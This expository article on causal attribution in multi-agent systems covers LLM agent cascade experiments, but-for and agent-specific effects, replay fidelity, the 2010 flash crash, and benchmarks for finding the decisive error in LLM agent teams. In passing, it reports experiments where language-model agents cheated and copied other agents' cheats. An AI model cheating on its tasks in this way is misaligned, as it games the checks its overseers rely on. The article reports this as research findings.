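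Experimenting on whole populations takes a lot of resources, and each run yields only one outcome for the group. With language-model agents, an experimenter can instead question a single agent many times and calculate from its answers what a population would do. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried this with agents that decide whether to share a political post. The prompt contained the post and told the agent that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post. They asked 200 times for each combination of m and k to estimate f(m, k), the probability that the agent would share the post. Since they kept the post fixed and chose m themselves, any change in the answers as m varied was a response to the other agents.

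An agent in a network gets another chance to share each time one more of its contacts does. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is therefore

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

For example, if f(1, k) is 0.1 and f(2, k) is 0.3, then F(2, k) is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. Baumann and Starnini used this in a standard theory of how behaviour spreads through networks and compared the predictions with simulations in which a language model made every decision for 1,000 agents. The predictions closely matched how far each post spread and how many initial sharers it needed to spread widely.

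They matched only if the measurement accounted for how many accounts an agent followed. An agent almost never shared a post after seeing 2 of its 10 contacts share it, but an agent that saw 20 of 100 contacts share it did so with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Averaging over these differences made most posts seem to spread more easily than they did, but for a post about gun rights on a sparse network, it underestimated the final proportion of agents that shared the post by up to 50 percentage points.

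Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that close agreement was to be expected, because their agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. The study used one small model, one prompt and four posts, yet it still needed about two million queries per post. Real agents remember earlier events and read what others write, so an experimenter would have to vary much more. Leaving out the relevant context can produce misleading results. When Vaid's agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but that rate was little help in predicting what they would do when they could see an accepted cheat.

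### A test for the hundred sellers

To test whether fast sellers drive slow ones, a regulator could run the actual programs in a test market and toss a separate coin for each fast agent at every step. On heads, the agent sells one unit more than it chose to, and on tails one unit less. The coins are unrelated to the news, so the news can't produce a link between a coin and a slow agent's next sale. For a fast agent F and a slow agent S, half the difference between S's average next sale after F's heads and after F's tails estimates how much S responds to each extra unit F is forced to sell. The estimate from the log was 0.8, but the true value is 0.

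No experiment can show that an influence is exactly zero, so the regulator has to decide how small an influence must be to count as negligible. The table gives the approximate number of steps needed for a 95% margin of error of 0.2.

| What the regulator tests | News not recorded | News recorded exactly |
|---|---|---|
| one fast agent's effect on one slow agent | 120 | 24 |
| all 2,500 pairs, allowing for the number of tests | 570 | 115 |
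| all fast agents together, with one coin for the group | 97 | a handful |

Every step tests all 2,500 pairs, so they don't need separate experiments. Adjusting for a record of the news helps by removing most of the variation in the slow agents' sales. This adjustment matters most for the group test, because averaging over fifty slow agents cancels their separate errors but not their common response to the news.

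The group test takes little effort, but it would miss influences that cancel out, for example if half the slow agents copy the fast ones and the other half do the opposite. Using a separate coin for each fast agent would reveal those influences. It would still miss a slow agent that sells when exactly one of two fast agents has sold, because neither coin affects its sales on average. To find that agent, the regulator can also test whether slow agents respond when two coins match. This adds 61,250 comparisons, but the stricter threshold needed for so many tests raises the number of steps only from 570 to about 760.

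The overrides have to resemble ordinary sales. In one of Vaid's experiments, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written, so an artificial stimulus can make influence look weaker than it is. The forced sales must also move the price in the test market. Otherwise, as with paper accounts, the test would miss any influence that passes through the price.

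## But-for tests: removing an agent and running events again

A regulator who has run the coin-toss experiment knows how the programs usually respond to each other, but still has to explain one particular crash. Under the but-for test, which applies to single events like this, an agent's act is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without that act.

Let R be the record of the day, x the agent's actual act, x′ the act that replaces it, and Y = 1 if the floor broke. The effect of the act is the drop in the probability of harm when x′ replaces x:

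drop = P(Y = 1 | R) − P(Y_x′ = 1 | R).

The record shows that the floor broke, so the first term is 1. A drop of 1 means the floor would certainly have held, and a drop of 0 means it would have broken anyway. The drop is between 0 and 1 when the record isn't enough to determine what would have happened.

To use the formula, an analyst must decide which act x′ stands for, how the other agents behave after the change, and how to treat chance. Any of these choices can reverse the result.

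### Choosing the substitute action

Suppose that exactly 60 agents sold, 30 fast and 30 slow, so one fewer sale would have saved the floor. The but-for result for a fast seller F depends on what F does instead of selling.

| What F does instead | Sales within the two steps | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| holds | 59 | 1 |
| sells one step later | 60 | 0 |
| decides again by its own rule, which sells on such news 90% of the time | 59 or 60 | 0.1 |

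A slow seller that waits one step sells too late to count, so the same delay gives a drop of 1. An investigator who used delay as the substitute would blame only the slow sellers, although every sale contributed equally.

Researchers have chosen different substitutes. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) covers methods that delete, replace or neutralise an event and then rerun the rest. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, has the agent decide again from the same position, as in the last row of the table. This measures how sensitive the outcome was to the decision and suits a one-off slip. But a program that always sells on such news would score zero even when its sale was decisive, because it would make the same decision again. Shah's software can avoid this problem by forcing a particular action, but the investigator has to choose which one.

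Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, a study of road accidents, use the safest available action. They change what some agents do at one step, keep the others' recorded actions for that step, and then have every agent behave as safely as possible. In the seller example, every fast agent is assigned no responsibility. At most 50 agents can sell at the first step, and if all the slow agents then hold, the floor is not breached, whatever F did. The slow sellers are assigned all the responsibility because they had the last chance to prevent the crash. The Granger-based scores described earlier assigned 97% of it to the fast sellers.

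No substitute for the agent's act is neutral. If the agent had a duty, such as a limit on how much it could sell, the obvious substitute is an act that would have complied with it. Without such a duty, reporting the results for several substitutes is safer.

### Letting the other agents respond

The investigator also has to decide whether the other agents repeat their recorded acts or respond to the change. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) alters one of a language model's replies in a finished conversation and then replays the user's later messages as recorded, although the user might have written something else. This keeps the comparison simple, but it removes any influence that passes through other agents.

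Suppose that on the day with 80 sales, 40 fast and 40 slow, the slow agents ignore the feed and sell only if the price dips after the first step. A dip takes at least 40 sales. If F holds and everyone else repeats their recorded acts, there are 79 sales and the floor still breaks. If the slow agents may respond, the 39 fast sales don't cause a dip, no slow agent sells, and the floor doesn't break. The drop for F and for each of the other 39 fast sellers is 0 when the recorded acts are repeated and 1 when the slow agents may respond. Each slow seller's drop is 0 in both versions.

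If the slow agents had read the feed instead, F's drop would have been 0 either way, and the sales log could have been identical. So an investigator needs to know what the agents respond to before running the but-for test, and the experiments in the last section can establish that.

### Keeping or redrawing chance

Many agents are partly random. Suppose that each of the hundred independently sells with probability 0.6 on news this bad, and that 60 did. If we keep the other agents' random draws as they were that day, making F hold leaves 59 sales, and the drop is 1. If we redraw them, the floor may hold even when F sells, so we have to compare two probabilities:

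P(crash if F sells, others redrawn) − P(crash if F holds, others redrawn).

Removing F's sale lowers the risk by only about 8 percentage points, from just under 58% to just under 50%. This difference measures how much the sale raised the risk on a day like this one. Attribution is about what happened on the day itself, so the rerun should keep the same random draws.

Keeping the same random draws isn't always possible, even in principle. Suppose a slow agent sells with probability 0.6 after a price dip and 0.4 without one. The price dipped and the agent sold. Unlimited experiments would establish only those two probabilities, which are consistent with any chance from zero to two-thirds that the agent would have sold without the dip. The chance is zero if every draw that makes the agent sell after a dip makes it hold without one. It is two-thirds if every draw that makes the agent sell without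 a dip also makes it sell after one. This is an example of the arbitrariness that Dawid and Musio see in counterfactuals.

### Effects that pass through other agents

When other agents can respond to an act, a large drop in harm doesn't show how the act made a difference. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis while a clinician decides whether to override it. The AI recommended treatment C, and the patient did badly. Suppose the patient would have recovered if the AI had recommended treatment E. That could be because E is the better treatment, or because the clinician would have distrusted E, overridden the AI, and chosen something better than either. In the second case, it would be misleading to fault the AI for not recommending E.

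The agent-specific effect isolates the part of an act's effect that passes through chosen agents, here the clinician. It uses three worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, everyone responds, and we note what the clinician does.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did.
3. The AI recommends C and repeats its recorded later actions, but the clinician does what the clinician did in world 1.

The effect is the probability of recovery in world 3 minus the probability in world 2. In the example where sellers watch the price, F holds in world 1, so the slow agents hold too. In world 3, all 40 fast agents sell as recorded while the slow agents hold, which makes 40 sales, and the floor survives. F's holding therefore has an effect of 1 through the slow agents, the same as its total effect. F's own sale only raised the count from 79 to 80, which made no difference by itself.

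Triantafyllou and colleagues show that the older path-specific effect, which uses only two worlds, can't express this quantity. One version holds the AI's later actions fixed and blocks the treatment's direct effect on the patient. This version is always zero for a clinician who looks only at the patient's condition, even though a different treatment would have changed that condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions. Unblocking the direct effect solves this problem, but the result can then be positive for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

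In general, even experimental data can't determine the agent-specific effect, for the same reason they couldn't determine what the slow agent would have done without a dip. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that data are enough under an assumption they call noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that a higher random draw never produces a lower value, whatever the circumstances. Under this assumption, the right answer for the slow agent is two-thirds. But they also show how to build a model that satisfies the assumption for any observed pattern of behaviour, so observation can't refute the assumption.

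They also assume that the random influences on different agents are independent. This assumption is doubtful for agents built on the same language model, because their errors tend to coincide. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave hidden common causes to future work.

The researchers tested the measure in two simulations. In one, six agents cross a small network and succeed only if two of them finish at each of three exits. The researchers knew the true causal model, so they could check their estimates. Errors of up to 0.05 in the agents' assumed probabilities made the estimates only slightly less accurate, but assuming a wrong order for the actions could make them much worse.

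The other simulation modeled sepsis treatment. From failed treatments, the researchers collected 9,197 alternative actions by the AI or the clinician that would have led to success with a probability of at least 0.8. Even when the clinician trusted the AI a good deal, close to 40% of the AI's alternatives had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so many of the AI's apparent mistakes mattered mainly because of how the clinician would have responded to a different action. As it should, the clinician-specific effect fell to zero when the clinician always accepted the AI's advice, while the path-specific effect stayed positive. The true causal model was unknown, but the results held under five other randomly chosen orders.

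A follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), splits an act's total effect into a part that passes through agents and a part that passes through the state of the environment, then divides the first part among individual agents.

### Replay in practice

With software agents, an investigator can sometimes restore the system to the moment before an act, change the act, and let events run again. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this with agents that perform simulated office work. They re-execute the recorded actions from the start and check that every tool output matches byte for byte. Then they replace one action and let the agent continue five times. They subtract the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent continues five times from its original action.

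The placebo matters because a second attempt may go differently even if nobody changes anything. Canale and Soulis began with 78 failures that the agents had repeated in most of their fresh attempts. When they replayed the original action, 16 of the 78 cases succeeded in at least two of five runs. Without a placebo, an investigator might credit those successes to the change being tested. Likewise, a crash that disappears when F holds might also have disappeared if F had sold.

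Five runs are also far too few to measure a small effect on a single event. For the sellers who sell with probability 0.6, the drop was 8 percentage points. Getting a 95% margin of error that small would take about 300 runs with F selling and 300 with F holding. If each pair of runs uses the same random draws for the other 99 agents, about 45 pairs are enough, because most of the chance variation cancels. Shah reports intervals with every estimate but notes that sharing draws is hard once language-model agents have read different things.

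Redrawing also makes it harder to find the important step. An agent that decides again at an early step also decides again at every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore locates the cause at the latest step whose interval excludes zero, the last point at which a new decision could have prevented the failure. Shah has tested this rule only on small artificial models with planted causes.

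A replay can reproduce the original's random draws if it starts from the same seed, the number that initialises a random generator, and from the same point in the sequence that follows. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) ran several simulated tasks, saved them at 24 points in all, restored exact copies, and continued each with a fixed script while tools failed at random. The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when they failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved state didn't include the run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed every difference.

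Agreement among replays is therefore no evidence that they match the original. Checking only the final outcome would also have missed the problem, because the script retried failed tools until they worked and always reached the same result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no report of how often restored runs match the original for any of the replay methods they examined.

Another way to keep a replay faithful is to reuse recorded tool outputs. If an agent searched a database, the replay can supply the recorded answer instead of searching again. This works only until the agent asks something it didn't ask the first time, after which the investigator needs a working copy of the environment. In a small trial by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had already diverged from the original run. Running the real tools again may be unacceptable, since replaying a refund would pay the customer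 twice. Shah leaves such tools out of scope.

Replaying events exactly is harder when a model runs on a provider's servers. Even with random sampling turned off, the model's output can vary with how the provider groups requests, because the grouping changes how the arithmetic rounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared four pairs of identical calls to a hosted model with the same seed, and none matched, while all 34 calls to a model they served themselves did. Four pairs is a small sample, but it is safer to assume that chance varies anew each time a hosted model is rerun. An investigator can then estimate how much an act raised the risk of harm, but cannot replay the event itself. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time anyone investigates, and if the episode involved people or other firms' programs, nobody can restore those.

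### No seller passes, but the feed does

Suppose a regulator could obtain all hundred programs, their random states and the feed. If it replays the day with 80 sales but has F hold, there are 79 sales and the floor still breaks. The same is true for each of the other 79 sellers. The earlier choices hardly matter here, because a delayed sale removes at most one sale from the count and no agent responds to another. Even if every agent sold with probability 0.8 and the regulator redrew the random states, fewer than 60 sales would be so unlikely that F's decision would make almost no difference to whether the floor broke.

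If the regulator instead keeps every agent and replaces the bad news with an ordinary item, no agent sells and the crash does not happen. The shared signal is therefore a but-for cause of the crash, though no individual agent is. The crash was overdetermined, meaning that more causes were present than were needed to produce it. Theories of actual causation try to modify the but-for test to handle such cases.

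The signal passes the but-for test because changing it changes 80 decisions at once. Making any 21 of the sellers hold would also have saved the floor. If 50 of the sellers ran on one language model, replacing it with a more cautious version that held would have left only 30 sales. The model's developer might then pass a test that every individual agent fails. The result for the feed also depends on the substitute signal, since slightly milder news that led 65 agents to sell would still have broken the floor.

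The result suggests that a pause in trading after alarming news could have helped prevent the harm, whereas restraining any one seller would not have. It does not make the feed's publisher culpable, because the news may have been true and the publisher may have had a duty to publish it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of the loss in the next fifteen, with no news to explain either movement. The American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint staff report that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of it.

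According to the regulators, worries about European debt had already unsettled the market when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures), worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program aimed to trade 9% of the previous minute's volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, probably bought the first batch. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. As they traded back and forth, volume rose, and the program responded by selling faster. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 2:45:28, the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

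The report doesn't name the seller, but many news outlets reported that it was Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney (2010), the firm replied that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

The report compares the sale with an earlier one, in which the same firm took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May, the program sold that many in about 20 minutes. This suggests a counterfactual in which the firm makes the same sale slowly, rather than not at all. The comparison gives some support to the view that speed mattered, but the market was also under more stress on 6 May. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and must have sold around 40,000 more by about 2:51, while prices were recovering. Fast selling alone therefore wasn't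 enough to make the market fall, but it could still have been a but-for cause in the conditions before the pause.

The result of removing the program also depends on whether other traders can respond. Between 2:32 and 2:45, among investors who were building up or reducing a position rather than trading in and out, sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net and buyers bought about 50,000. If we remove the program's 35,000 and keep everyone else's trades as recorded, sales no longer exceed purchases. But some of those buyers may have bought only because the price had fallen, and some sellers may have sold for the same reason. The subtraction therefore doesn't show what would have happened if both groups could respond to the program's absence.

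For *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records of every E-mini transaction over four days, with an identifier for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these traders' holdings were related to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days. The 16 together never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling.

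An agent can follow its normal rule and still be a but-for cause, as a fast seller was when the slow ones watched the price. The test's result also depends on what replaces the agent's actual behavior. If the high-frequency traders had kept their 2,000 contracts, there would have been less selling at the worst moment, but if they had been absent, somebody else would have had to buy the first 3,300. Kirilenko and colleagues explicitly draw no causal conclusions from the link between holdings and prices, because each affects the other.

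In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with "spoofing", or placing orders to move the price with no intention of trading. They alleged that his large sell orders, placed too far from the market price to trade at once, had materially contributed to the crash. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, puts the alleged profits at $40 million. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but neither offence requires proof that the defendant caused a crash.

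Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, disputed the alleged link. They used records, timed to the millisecond, of buy and sell orders, including those that never led to a trade. They found that orders far from the market price had little or no relation to later price movements, and concluded that Sarao was probably not a but-for cause. In their view, the large sale and the unsettled market together adequately explained the crash, and they built a simulation in which that combination could produce one. They also argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, nobody could have foreseen it.

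Aldrich and colleagues' evidence against Sarao's role is fairly strong where it concerns the usual effect of orders like his. But they concede that some programs might have been watching for orders far from the current price that day, and might have driven other traders out of the market. Nobody can rule this out afterwards. Their simulation shows that a crash was possible without Sarao, but it doesn't show that this one would have happened without him.

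Others have questioned the large seller's role. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market-data firm Nanex argued that the seller never placed orders that would trade immediately, which would mean it waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from the seller, Waddell & Reed, found that about half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. Their data show how the seller traded, but not how other traders would have behaved without it.

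| Claim | Counterfactual it needs | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The large sale caused the crash | the firm sells over several hours, or not at all | how others would have traded at higher prices |
| High-frequency traders made it worse | they keep their contracts, or stay out | who else would have bought and sold |
| Sarao contributed | the spoofing orders are absent | whether any program reacted to them |
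| The unsettled market was to blame | the same trades on a calm day | whether there would have been enough buyers |

Kirilenko and colleagues could see which account made each trade, but not the orders that never traded, which include the kind Sarao placed. The exchange's public order data show those orders but not who placed them. Combining the two datasets would fill both gaps, but it would still show only what traders did. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts don't have the rules of the programs active that day, can't reproduce the human traders' strategies, and can't repeat the event.

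Traders may even have been relying on the same faulty signal. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began arriving late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling the reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices they saw, or the rush of trading may have caused the delay. The regulators didn't think data delays were the primary factor, and Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. To find out whether accurate reports would have prevented the crash, an investigator would have to know how each firm's program reacts to stale prices.

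## Finding the decisive error in teams of language-model agents

A small team of language-model agents is much easier to investigate than a stock market. The agents work on one task with a known right answer, they usually take turns, and their developer has the log and can often run them again. Most research on attribution in such teams is about how to identify, from the log of a failed run, the agent and the step that made it fail. Developers want this information so they know what to repair.

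### Two definitions of the culprit

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Exactly one agent acts at each step. Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone, and let the later ones change accordingly. Call the resulting run τ^(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if

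Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

The decisive error is the earliest mistake that passes a but-for test, meaning that the team would have avoided the failure if the agent had taken the correct action instead.

As with the sellers, the result depends heavily on what happens after the change. Zhang, Yin and colleagues have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the earliest mistake in any run decisive, even a harmless one, because no mistake came before it and the adjustment removes all later ones. In most later papers, the agents continue on their own after the correction, which avoids the problem.

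Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the culprit differently. They look for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every possible continuation from step t fails.

On this definition, an early mistake isn't the failure step as long as another agent has the job of catching it and still could.

The two definitions can name different agents. Suppose a team has to report a company's revenue for 2025, which was $48 million.

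| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | asks for the figure from the company's annual report |
| 2 | Researcher | opens the report, misreads it and returns $84 million |
| 3 | Writer | drafts an answer with $84 million |
| 4 | Checker | approves the draft without comparing it with the report, as it was supposed to |
| 5 | Writer | submits the approved draft |

Assume that the Writer can't open the report and always submits what the Checker approves. Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have saved the run. Both errors are therefore decisive, and the Researcher made the earlier one. But the run could still have succeeded after step 2, because the Checker might have caught the wrong figure. Failure became inevitable only at step 4, so the Checker is the culprit under Chen and colleagues' definition.

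A developer who expects any researcher to misread a number now and then would probably rather repair the Checker. However, looking for the point of no return shifts blame towards whoever had the last chance to prevent the harm, much as the safest-action rule for road accidents blamed only the slow sellers. The search is also hard to apply literally to agents that behave partly at random, because there is nearly always some small chance of a rescue. The Writer might notice, for instance, that $84 million looks odd. If every such continuation counts as possible, failure is hardly ever inevitable before the last step. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whose job it was to catch the mistake, but their formula doesn't include that judgement about roles. The next section covers degrees of responsibility, which make it unnecessary to choose between the two agents.

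### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built Who&When, a set of 184 failure logs from 127 teams. The tasks are questions that take several steps to answer, often with web searches. Of the logs, 126 come from teams assembled by a program and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team with an orchestrator and specialists for tasks such as web browsing, and have up to 130 steps.

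Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. Each labelled a third of them and flagged the labels they were unsure of, which came to between 15% and 30%. They discussed those until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. They had instructions to choose a single agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, and to choose the one with the most serious mistake if several had. This differs slightly from the formal definition, because the most serious mistake may not be the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

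GPT-4o then tried to identify the agent and step responsible for each failure in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly deciding which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best at finding the right agent, with 53.5% accuracy, but it found the right step only 8.7% of the time, less than the 11.6% expected from random guessing. Reading step by step was best at finding the right step, with 14.2% accuracy, and found the right agent 32% of the time. On logs of more than about 90 steps, every method's step accuracy was close to zero.

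Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may act many times, so a prediction can name the right agent but the wrong step. Some agents are also at fault more often than others. In Magentic-One's logs, it was usually the web-browsing agent. In a team of five, always naming the agent most often at fault would be right at least a fifth of the time, compared with 12% for a random guess.

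Some of the low accuracy on steps seems to have had little to do with the difficulty of identifying causes. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the experts' instructions to the prompt. On the Magentic-One logs, these changes raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6% to 24% when the model was given the whole log at once and the task's correct answer.

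### Training a model to find the error

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts the existing methods into language models that judge the log, causal inference, and spectrum-based analysis, which compares many replays of a failed task. Some of the models that judge the log are trained for the purpose.

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way. They needed far more examples than experts could label, so they generated over 2,000 from six agent systems. In successful runs, they corrupted an action at a random step and let the run continue. If it then failed, they labelled the corrupted step as the decisive error. In failed runs, they started at the first step and had another model, given the right answer, propose a small correction that didn't reveal the answer. They let the run continue from there, and if it still failed, they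 moved on to the next step. They labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive error.

During training, half of the model's reward depended on naming the right agent and half on getting close to the right step. The step half was multiplied by exp(−d²/2) for a guess d steps away, so it fell to 61% of its maximum for a guess one step off and 14% for a guess two steps off.

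The labels for failed runs can be wrong by chance, because the search stops at the first success without repeating it. Suppose the real error is at step 20, and a run resumed from any earlier step has a 5% chance of succeeding regardless of the correction. The chance that one of the nineteen earlier steps is labeled instead is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. Labels from injected faults are less prone to this problem. But every run with an injected fault has exactly one culprit by design, like the runs with planted adversaries in the accountability experiments, and injected faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

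### Tracing how an error spreads

Other methods first work out which steps depended on which. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes one called EMFA, which starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces the information backwards. In the revenue example, it goes from the submitted answer through the approval and the draft to the Researcher's figure. A language model then reads these steps in order and marks where an error enters, where agents pass it on, and where somebody corrects it. It would probably mark the Researcher as the source of the error and the Writer as passing it on.

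EMFA also searches for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Each search yields at most two candidates, and the model judges which repair would have prevented the failure. Removing the loop search lowered step accuracy on the automatically assembled teams from 50% to 33%.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition for drawing an arrow between two steps. A model must judge that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. If two researchers had both returned $84 million, neither result would be necessary, so neither would meet this condition. To test a candidate step, the method corrects the log up to and including that step, keeps the original log after it, and has a model estimate the outcome. This test has the same drawback as any that holds the other agents to their recorded actions. With step 2 corrected, the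 Writer in the combined log still drafts $84 million, unless the judging model allows for the change.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, reverse the arrows, which they call causal inversion. They argue that information flows in the opposite direction to the causes of good or bad performance. Their own example doesn't support this, because the bad data and the cause of the failure both go from the agent that collects the data to the agent whose analysis fails. In the revenue example, reversed arrows would make the Writer's draft a cause of the Researcher's misreading.

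The reversal may still help the search, because following the reversed arrows from the final answer leads back to earlier steps. Leaving it out lowered step accuracy on the automatically assembled teams from 36% to 28%. The rest of the method multiplies each agent's Shapley value (an estimate of its average contribution) by how much the result would improve if that agent performed normally, then ranks the steps by their estimated effect on the failure.

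### Which scores are comparable

The results below are all for Who&When, with the same labels and without showing the method the right answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| whole log at once | 53% | 4% | 51% | 14% |
| step by step | 33% | 9% | 26% | 15% |
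| AgenTracer | 64% | 21% | 64% | 37% |
| EMFA | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

Accuracy has improved greatly since 2025, but the ranking of the best methods is still very uncertain. EMFA beat the previous best step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs by 3.45 percentage points, which is two logs out of 58. The original tests and EMFA's main results both use GPT-4o, so the improvement since 2025 comes from the method, and the table shows little about what current models could do. Newer models don't always do better. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, EMFA's step accuracy was 25% on the Magentic-One logs and 40% on the others, perhaps because its prompts suit GPT-4o.

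Other published figures don't belong in this table. DCFA improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27%, but it uses the correct answer. Causal inversion reached 36% on the assembled teams and 18% on Magentic-One, but Ma, Zhu and colleagues set aside only a tenth of the dataset, about 18 logs, for testing. Their figures for older methods match those published for all 184 logs, so they may be comparing results from different sets of logs.

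The highest scores come from another dataset, TracerTraj, generated by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) correctly identified 81% of the responsible agents and 63% of the decisive steps in it. Results can differ even on the same dataset. On TracerTraj's mathematics problems, Jiang and colleagues measured a step accuracy of 43% for AgenTracer, whereas the original AgenTracer paper reported 58%.

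Chen and colleagues tested methods on TraceElephant, their own set of 220 failures, labelled using their own definition of the decisive error. An agent that could look up any part of the log and knew the task's correct answer identified which agent was at fault 66% of the time and which step 30% of the time. These figures look similar to EMFA's on Magentic-One but may not be comparable, because a method could do well on one benchmark by naming researcher agents and on the other by naming checker agents.

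### Is there one culprit?

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that a failure has a single right attribution. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had led to failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. Experts may disagree because they prefer different strategies, such as searching the web first or writing code.

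This is limited evidence about the decisive error, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and some of their disagreement may reflect how strict each of them was. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had to choose one agent and one step, agreed more. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

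In and colleagues also blame the benchmarks for language models' low scores. They ranked steps by how many experts had marked them and measured how well a model's ranking matched. On the Magentic-One logs, the best single model scored 0.44 out of 1, clearly better than the 0.13 for a random ranking. But the measure gives partial credit, and 0.44 is low enough that the models' own errors could still explain much of their poor performance.

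Ma, Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence of a problem with the labels when they reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One logs in Who&When. They judged the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of these, the team had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, an instruction and its execution were both faulty. In one log, for example, the orchestrator told the web browser to click a control that didn't exist, and the browser clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. These percentages are rough because there were so few logs, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the measured failure is disagreement over labels.

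### What the log leaves out

Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it was given. Chen and colleagues estimate that this gap makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. In the revenue example, if the log didn't show what the Researcher saw, nobody could tell a misreading from an error in the report itself. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system from their own logs, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%, and agent accuracy from 66% to 54%.

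Even a complete record of inputs wouldn't contain every influence. All the agents in Who&When's automatically assembled teams run on GPT-4o, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the Checker did open the report and misread it exactly as the Researcher had, the log would show two errors by two agents, but the model they share might be what needs repair, and it isn't a step in any log.

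### Would the correction have saved the run?

A decisive error is defined by what would have happened without it, and only some studies test this by running the agents again.

| Work | What it re-ran |
|---|---|
| Who&When, EMFA, DCFA | nothing; experts or models judged the effect of a correction |
| AgenTracer | failed runs from each corrected step in turn, to create labels |
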